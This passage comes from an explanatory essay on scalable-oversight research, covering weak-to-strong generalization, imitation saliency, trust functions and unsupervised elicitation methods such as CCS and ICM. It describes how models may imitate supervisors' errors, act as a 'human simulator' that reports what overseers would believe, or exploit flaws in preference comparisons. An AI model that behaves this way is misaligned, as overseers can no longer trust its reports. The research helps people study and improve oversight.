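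### A small model in place of people

The researchers had in mind an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, far more than people could check for safety. Nobody could test human supervision of such an assistant in 2023, because none existed and people wouldn't have had the correct answers needed to score it. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of people and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI, on tasks for which they had the correct answers.

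For each task they trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that trains on correct answers to half of the questions. It then answers the other half, and these answers, some of them wrong, become the weak labels.
2. The strong student is a large base model that trains on the weak labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model that trains on correct answers. Its score shows how well the large model can do the task.

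The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. To score a student, the researchers calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, though the student can still make mistakes.

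Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels would elicit knowledge the strong model already had. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to indicate which judgement to make. Similarly, someone who knows little about mushrooms might sort 1,000 of them into edible and poisonous and get 200 wrong. An expert who looks at the two piles will soon see what the sorting is for and could do it better, without learning anything about mushrooms from the sorter.

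### Results on three kinds of task

The researchers used 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a text is positive or negative. They turned each set into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. They also used chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move, and the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, where it had to predict which of two answers a human rater had preferred.

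Students outperformed their supervisors in virtually every setting, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An extra term in the loss, up to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
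| Raters' preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the answers themselves, by 0.1 to 0.2 |

In chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap than a smaller one with the same supervisor. Some students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model with no extra training. The models had seen games between players rated 1800 or higher in pretraining, so bad labels could make them play below the level they had already reached. Results improved when the small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. People might similarly start by aligning a model only slightly better than themselves, then use it to supervise its successor. But in the experiment, using a chain of models helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences.

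The poor result on preferences matters most because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues improved it by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad answers, without labels showing which ones the raters preferred. They compare this to the model trained on Amazon reviews that came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. Predicting text on a subject seems to make the relevant concepts more salient, meaning more prominent in the model's internal representation.

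In another experiment, on some of the language tasks, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from a large model's internal activity. It averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct answers. When the model had first been trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, even where the student answered wrongly. But training the classifier still required correct labels, which the people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have.

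### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training rewards the student for matching the supervisor whether the supervisor is right or wrong. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for standing by its own answers:

L = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, and the student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at 0, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is. For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

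The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives a 60% chance that a statement is true, while the student leans towards false, which the formula counts as 0%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 60%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 0%, or 15%, so the student can keep answering false.

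A student could satisfy the extra term by confidently answering yes to everything. To prevent this, the program sets the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch count as yes. That works when yes and no are equally common among the correct answers, but essays and research plans have no obvious equivalent. The extra term would also reinforce any misconception the student already had.

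With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With this loss, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 sets of questions that were hard enough to tell the models apart. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI's results also suggest a small effect for models of this size. The group tried several other changes, such as deleting suspicious labels and training a fresh copy of the student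 on the first student's answers, but none helped consistently. The group suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks.

EleutherAI also offers a possible explanation for why the method works. The weak labels fit the supervisor's habits better than they fit the truth, since the supervisor produced them. But the student starts with a stronger bias toward the truth than toward those habits, and limited training doesn't reverse this. The explanation depends on the supervisor's habits being unfamiliar to the student.

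### The human simulator

Models trained on human text learn a lot about human habits. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described what could go wrong. Its example, like the one about people who only look happy on camera, involves an AI that predicts what a camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. The AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one plan might replace it with a fake that looks perfect on camera. The part of the AI that predicts the footage, the predictor, would have to represent the swap in some way.

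Suppose the developers train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get the same loss, because they give the same answers in all of these cases. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. When the diamond is a fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

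Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If people mislabel five cases in 100, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels in those five cases. A perfect human simulator also predicts the mistakes, so its answers always match the labels and training favours it.

Burns and colleagues call their version of this worry imitation saliency. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so training it on human labels might lead it to predict what its supervisors would say instead of answering as well as it can. Their strong students were never pretrained to predict small models, so the experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be.

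The students copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they share a wrong answer on at least 10%. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

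Unexpectedly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging if it holds for human supervisors, but there is good reason to doubt that it does. A small model's mistakes are probably odd and hard for a large model to predict, whereas human mistakes are common in the large model's training text. If a person labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, that mistake has already appeared many times in the student's training text, so the student can easily learn to predict similar ones.

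Other experiments support this doubt, because the kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. When Burns and colleagues made the wrong labels random, students became much more accurate than the labels because they had no pattern to copy. This resembles how ChessFormer's vote removed its players' individual blunders. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest questions, students learned the error much faster.

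In the most extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each question and asked what the student thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. The test exaggerates the danger, because when people label new questions, the questions don't contain the labelers' answers. But it shows that a much stronger student will follow its supervisor almost completely if following is easy enough.

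Collecting more labels wouldn't solve this. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited weak labels should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a simple statistical model, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth.

### Labels from people in a hurry

Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), the supervisors were adult workers who were given too little time to write example answers to users' requests and choose between pairs of answers. The researchers used this material to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of their experiments used small models as supervisors,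 on school mathematics, database queries and requests that a model should answer safely.

In the small-model experiments, students trained on flawed example answers did better than the supervisors that wrote those answers, but much worse than students trained on correct examples. Burns and colleagues had mostly tested yes-or-no questions, so this result extends the effect to written answers.

The usual next stage of post-training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers, then brought little or no further improvement. Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They attribute the failure to the constraint that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. A weak constraint lets the model learn to exploit mistakes in the comparisons, while one strong enough to prevent this also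 stops the model from changing enough to unlearn the errors in the examples. DPO worked when they replaced the unreliable comparisons with ones based on the correct answers.

They got better results by using the comparisons to repair the examples. For each request, a supervisor compares the original example with an answer written by the student. If the supervisor prefers the student's answer, that answer replaces the original, and a fresh copy of the model trains on the improved set. This beat DPO whether the supervisors were small models or the human workers.

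This experiment is closer to the real problem than OpenAI's, because the supervisors made human mistakes and the student had been pretrained on human text. The improvement shows that unreliable human judgement can still help a model like this. But the workers mainly lacked time, and hurried mistakes are probably more random than misconceptions people would defend after an hour's thought. GPT-4o also graded the answers to users' requests against reference answers, so it could have missed errors it shared with the student.

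Imitation saliency predicts that if people and a small model gave equally accurate labels, a student should copy more of the people's errors than the small model's. The questions in TruthfulQA would suit testing this, because people tend to get them wrong in the same way.

### Tasks that people had already covered

Burns and colleagues' other main worry is what they call pretraining leakage. Their language tasks included simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained people answering similar questions well. Training on the weak labels may have done little more than lead the student to answer like those people. Nobody has written down superhuman judgements for a model to imitate, so it might be much harder to get them from a model.

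For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples did about as well on many tasks as training on the correct answers, which is one sign that the models' ability to do the tasks was easy to bring out.

To test the effect without leakage, Burns and colleagues used two image models trained with a method called DINO on photographs without labels or captions. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The researchers then used these labels to train a simple classifier on the DINO models' internal activity, and tested it on 10,000 other photographs.

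| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that no one demonstrated in the pretraining data. This answers the strongest form of the worry, that the method works only when the model has already seen people do the task.

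The experiment doesn't show that weak labels can bring out knowledge that people lack. The task was to name ordinary objects, and pictures of the same kind of object look alike in ways that a model can learn without labels. Programs that hide a deliberate flaw may not resemble each other in this way. The DINO models also weren't trained to predict human behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test imitation saliency.

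In 2023, language models with abilities that no person had demonstrated were mostly hypothetical. The system that found the counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture now has at least one such ability. Researchers could therefore look for leakage-free tests in mathematics. For instance, they could have a weak supervisor label which approaches to a problem are promising, then check the labels against proofs found later.

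### How much pretraining the effect needs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what pretraining contributes. In their mathematical model, each question is a point in d-dimensional space, and the right answer depends only on its position along one direction. The student has to find this direction, and the supervisor has found one that is partly right.

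A student that starts at random is almost uncorrelated with the direction it needs to learn, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. Their correlation is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions. Each training example moves the student a little, but almost all of the movement is noise from the other dimensions. For the hard kinds of task that Yao and colleagues consider, this small correlation doesn't grow when the number of examples is proportional to d. The student learns essentially nothing even from correct labels, so it can't beat a supervisor that is partly right.

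The theory treats pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data varies most. Reviews, for instance, vary widely in whether the writer is pleased, so a model could find that direction without any labels. If the direction found in pretraining is close enough to the one that matters for the task, the student starts in a region where training moves it towards the right answer. The proof guarantees this only when the student starts within a set angle of the right direction, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the form of the task. In simulations, training worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

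Inside that region, the pull towards the truth has a strength of at least μ times the student's distance from it. The supervisor's systematic errors push the student off course with a strength of at most φ. Far from the truth, the pull is stronger. As the student gets closer, the pull weakens while the push stays the same, and from a distance of

φ / μ

the two can cancel out. The student's gains therefore level off, and the only ways to get closer are a less biased supervisor or a task with a stronger pull. In the simulations, training for much longer slowly brought the student's error back towards the supervisor's, as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes.

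Yao and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real language models. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, and trained each one on labels from a smaller model of the same family. The tasks were to judge which answers were more helpful or less harmful. Students made from the first 15 or so Pythia snapshots did not outperform their supervisor. Students made from later snapshots did, and their scores rose with further pretraining before fluctuating around a steady level.

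Unsurprisingly, a model with almost no pretraining can't judge whether an answer is helpful. The student did better when a simple classifier could more easily read the relevant concept from the snapshot's internal activity, and this measure predicted the student's success better than the pretraining loss did. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, it explained about 90% of the variation between snapshots. Part of this relationship follows from the setup, because the students were themselves simple classifiers on top of a frozen model.

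Pretraining may not be necessary in every setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a randomly initialized student can outperform its supervisor in a simpler mathematical model, and Yao and colleagues limit their claim to language models. The snapshots can't settle the question of leakage, because training on more text gives a model better concepts but also exposes it to more discussion of what is helpful or harmful. Talkie could help separate these two effects, since researchers could give it weak labels for a task that nobody had written about by 1930.

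### Which labels to trust

If systematic errors in the labels limit the student, it makes sense to remove the worst labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the supervisor was very bad. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used the supervisor's internal activity instead. They trained a small network, the trust function, to predict from that activity whether each label was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that the trust function scored highest.

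On knowledge questions, the supervisor was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 53%, but 98% of the labels that the trust function kept were right. These are the results for the largest student, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

| | Knowledge questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% |
| Student with randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
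| Student with trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student with correct labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

The knowledge questions also show a weakness of PGR. The student scored far above its supervisor before it had trained on any labels, so its existing knowledge alone gave it a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much the student improves from its own starting point, as a share of its improvement with correct labels. By this stricter measure, random weak labels recover 87% and trusted labels 101%.

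In chess, students trained on trusted labels did better than students trained on the same number of correct labels. But the trust function also chose which puzzles to include. When the researchers kept its puzzles and replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The official solutions also aren't always the only good moves. Stockfish rated many of the trusted moves marked wrong in the data at least as highly as the official ones.

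The process also worked when repeated, with each student supervising a larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model at the end of the chain scored 48.2%. The results were weaker for another family of models, OLMo 2, whose 13-billion-parameter student solved 41.5% of the chess puzzles with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

The trust function needs some correct labels to learn from. These can come from other questions, such as easier mathematics problems, but the format has to be similar. A trust function trained on multiple-choice questions worked poorly on chess. The trust function also tends to choose easier puzzles. Burns and colleagues had found that chess models trained only on easy puzzles, with correct labels, got better on average but no better at the hardest puzzles. A student whose supervisor is reliable only on easy questions may likewise improve on average but not on the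 hardest questions.

A bigger obstacle is that a program can't read people's internal activity in this way. With human supervisors, a trust function would have to rely on outward signs, such as how long someone took or how sure they said they were, and people can be very sure of a common misconception. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) avoid part of this problem by training a classifier to identify questions that the student can already answer. They use the student's own answers as labels for those questions, and the weak supervisor's labels only for the rest.

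### Which supervisor to choose

Developers may have several weak supervisors to choose from, such as small models, human experts and simple rules. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the most accurate one can be a bad choice, at least for simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, because these students inherit only the errors they can reproduce.

Suppose one teacher gives 20% of essays the wrong grade because of tiredness, while another gives only 10% the wrong grade but always marks down long essays. A student model can learn to mark down long essays, but it can't learn when the first teacher was tired. Given enough essays, the less accurate teacher will train the better student. In the paper's mathematical example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, while the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

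In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learned how much weight to give each of several supervisors, starting with questions on which they all agreed. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any information about their accuracy. This result is more reassuring in practice. The two results are compatible because the most accurate supervisor will often also be the best teacher, but another weighting might still have produced a better student.

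Unlabelled questions can't show whether a student will do better than its supervisor, however many there are. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations in which each of two supervisors gives the same answers, and only the correct answers differ. A student of the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other. The best mixture of the two supervisors gives the first a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other. Disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not errors they share, such as a common misconception.

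A limited number of correct labels can settle which candidate student to choose. The number needed depends on how much the candidates differ in ways that the unlabelled data leaves open, not on how complex the student model is. With few supervisors, it may be modest.

EleutherAI also sees a need for correct labels, because its results varied widely between tasks. Even if a model generalises as its supervisors intended, someone has to confirm that it did, using answers more reliable than the supervisors' own.

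## Training a model on labels it produces itself

If a model already has the concepts of truth and helpfulness, a short description of the task might bring them out as well as human labels do, and would keep supervisors' mistakes out of training. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because the model supplies all the labels itself.

### Reading truth from internal activity

An early method ignored what a model writes and looked only at its internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's activity for each one and trained a small classifier to turn the two recordings into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), minimises

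L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. That alone would let the classifier answer 50% to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of 0.05, while 50% for both gives 0.25.

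Over ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Another test put a series of wrong answers before each question to lead the models into giving more. This didn't lower most models' accuracy much, but one fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still scored 83.8% on that model, so the model's internal activity still distinguished true from false when its answers became less accurate.

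The weakness of CCS is that many properties besides truth are consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise.

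In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The classifiers often learned to detect the word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. When the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, the classifiers learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would think.

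### Labels that make sense together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require more of the labels than consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a base model finds easy to predict from one another. To measure this mutual predictability, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples and records the probability it gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

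P = Σ log p(label of one example | all the other labelled examples)

P is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. The program also counts contradictions, I, using simple rules such as "two different answers to the same sum can't both be true". The overall score is

U = αP − I

where α sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions. Wen and colleagues usually start with α at 50.

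Take four claims about two sums: 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 5 = 9. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the score works:

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims true, wrong claims false | 96% | −8.2 | 0 | −8.2 |
| All true | 97% | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |
| All false | 85% | −32.5 | 0 | −32.5 |
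| Correct claims false, wrong claims true | 70% | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Only 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 5 = 9 true | 50% | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

Labels that are all "true" are the easiest to predict, but they contradict each other on both sums, and the formula counts each contradiction twice. The last set of labels breaks no rule but follows no pattern, so the model can only guess. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves a pattern, but one that conflicts with how people use those words. CCS scores a set of labels and its reverse equally, so its users have to work out separately which of its two groups is the true one.

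With thousands of examples, no computer could try every possible set of labels. ICM therefore builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and asks the model for the most likely label given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
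4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often for larger falls and later in the search.

With the published settings, ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 points 61% of the time at the start, but only about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps it recover from poor starting labels. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. Once the search ends, the model trains on the labels it found.

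### Matching correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 base models. The model judged whether a proposed solution was right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and whether an answer was true on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. On Alpaca it chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user, and on a set of blog posts it guessed which of two posts a man had written.

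| Task | Base model asked directly | Trained or prompted with its own labels | With reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels were correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each was one crowdworker's opinion. The test scored Alpaca answers against the majority view of four people. So the model learned what a group would prefer better from its own labels than from individual opinions, much as models in the survey of manners came closer to the average rating than individual people did.

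The researchers hired five native English speakers to guess the bloggers' genders, and estimated that people get about 60% right. The model was clearly more accurate than these people, though specialists in writing style might do better. Pretraining should teach this skill, because knowing something about a writer helps to predict what comes next. The blogs can contain patterns linked to the writer's gender even if nobody is good at guessing it.

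Wen and colleagues also checked whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. They took correct labels and added random errors until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models trained on these labels did worse than those trained on ICM's. The researchers think this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

### An assistant without human preference labels

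The most ambitious test was training an assistant. The researchers had the Claude 4 Sonnet base model judge 5,000 pairs of answers, with only the instruction to say which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Many examples were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers split them into groups. They trained the model on all but one group, had it relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for each group.

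The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good.

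A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than people, scored the assistants' answers, and it may share some of Sonnet's misjudgements. The assistant still depended on people for its training tasks and for the description of a good answer.

A separate comparison of the reward models was less favourable to self-produced labels. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the model's own labels worked slightly better than 5,000 human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels worked better on average. On two difficult sets of questions, most of the reward models did little better than guessing, while the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. The LessWrong post announcing the research, also called *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, describes an earlier assistant based on Haiku that beat its human-supervised counterpart.

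The human labels became more useful for Sonnet. They should have become less useful if it had surpassed its labellers. Wen and colleagues expect this trend to change when models are broadly superhuman at these tasks.

### How much of the gain comes from the search

The base model may have scored only 60% on TruthfulQA because the prompt didn't make the task clear, rather than because it lacked the knowledge. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by showing base models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between asking directly and giving many examples with correct labels. The examples showed the form of the task, and the models already had much of the knowledge needed to do it.

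A simple form of bootstrapping did better still. The model labels some examples, the program makes the labels consistent, and the model then sees them as it labels more. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. It took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, while ICM took hours to label 256.

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the ICM results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46% before the search finished. Someone without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop. They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which had probably made the base models look worse than they were. On the gender task, the base model scored about 75% when they asked it directly, which left much less room for any method to improve the result.

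The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, which is that the consistency rule used the correct labels. It forced all the true answers to a question to share one label and all the false answers to share the other. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that isn't a capital. Once the model labels London false, the rule makes it label Rome and Moscow false too, even if its own predictions for them are uncertain.

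Adding data also helped more when the labels were correct. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, models trained on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points, while models trained on their own labels mostly didn't improve. Training on its own labels can help a model use what it already knows, but those labels contain little new information.

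### A liking for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems that mention the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. ICM had to find the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the description indicated that the sun mattered and people don't usually judge poems that way.

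Labels based on the sun would have been consistent, and easy to predict once the model learned the rule, but so would labels based on rhyme or length. Coherence only requires that the labels follow some rule, so the model's pretraining and the wording of the task determine which rule the search finds. ICM can find concepts that human text has made salient, but people have to supply any others, including their own unusual preferences.

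Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of methods like ICM and illustrate it with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and the other 70% never use it. Of that 70%, half put mustard on burgers and half something else, and within each half, half put ketchup on chips and half something else. On burgers alone, mustard is more common than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most common pair of choices, at 30%, while each of the other four pairs has 17.5%.

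ChessFormer's low-temperature play was in effect a vote on each move, whereas coherence is more like a vote on whole sets of answers. Voting on sets can favour correct answers. If a well-informed minority answers every question correctly and everyone else is wrong in different ways, the correct set can be the most common even if a wrong answer is more common on each question. However, a false set of answers could win in the same way if a minority shares a false doctrine, as astrologers do.

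Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on accuracy for a version of the method that also uses some correct labels. The limit rises with the probability the pretrained model assigns to the full set of correct answers. They say the supervision is already in the pretrained model. If the human writing it was trained on leads the model to give the correct answers a low probability, the proof guarantees very little.

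### Morals from base models

Elicitation also helps show whether models learn norms in pretraining or afterwards, which the survey of manners left open. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used ICM on four base models. On a sample of everyday judgements, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice, all four models' answers matched people's at least 81% of the time. Training on human labels gave similar results. The models must have learned most of this from ordinary text.

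The models did worse when they had to say which of two events was more pleasant. One example compares a child giggling through a game of hide-and-seek with the game tiring him out enough to take a nap. The smaller Llama model improved from 52% to 60% on such questions, compared with 65% to 86% on questions about everyday right and wrong. The ranking may be harder because people often write that an act is wrong but seldom write about which of two events is more pleasant.

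### Learning from easy questions

Supervisors could also train a model only on questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to harder ones. This approach is called easy-to-hard generalization. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that it often worked as well as training on hard questions with correct answers. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including by school grade. Since labels for hard questions are expensive and often wrong, they argue that it can be better to collect labels for easy questions, even when the hard ones matter most.

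Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are less optimistic. They measured difficulty by how thousands of models had done on six sets of questions, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Researchers sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than before training.

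They also found that questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. The correlation between the number of steps a maths problem needed and its difficulty for models was 0.49 in one set of problems and −0.08 in another. A supervisor who chooses questions that are easy for people may therefore choose some that are hard for the model. Part of their disagreement with Hase and colleagues may come from how each group measured difficulty.

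### Features more salient than truth

Elicitation is usually tested on favourable data, in which the correct labels split about evenly, every question has an answer, and nothing is more prominent than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, bootstrapping and several related methods, along with an easy-to-hard classifier trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

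In the first test, a model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem and had to choose between them. The prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The professor's opinion presumably stood out more to the model than these changes did, although it gave no information about which solution was right.

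The researchers then used comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each comment had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning (left-wing or right-wing), and the two were unrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's labels matched political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods picked out toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better, even when the prompt was about explicit ones.

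These results show the main difficulty with elicitation, which is that a model learns other concepts as thoroughly as it learns truth. It can judge truth without labels because people have written so much about what is true, but they have also written a great deal about what experts think and which side a politician is on. What people believe may be the hardest concept to distinguish from truth, since it agrees with the truth on most questions and is just as coherent.

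ICM's results on TruthfulQA may not show that it can tell the two apart. The model may recognise misconceptions because people have already debunked them, in which case the test doesn't show what would happen with a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* asked a similar system to explain how it was sorting the answers, and it described one group as scientifically supported and the other as myths and misconceptions. That fits this explanation, though a model's account of its own labels is weak evidence. When the same commenter gave the system a set of moral dilemmas, it sorted the answers into restraint and assertiveness, which is a coherent distinction but not one between right and wrong.

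This is close to the worry about imitation saliency, that a model will copy what its supervisors would say. Leaving out human labels removes one cause of this copying, but the model has still learned from its pretraining text what people would say.

### Rare cases and questions without an answer

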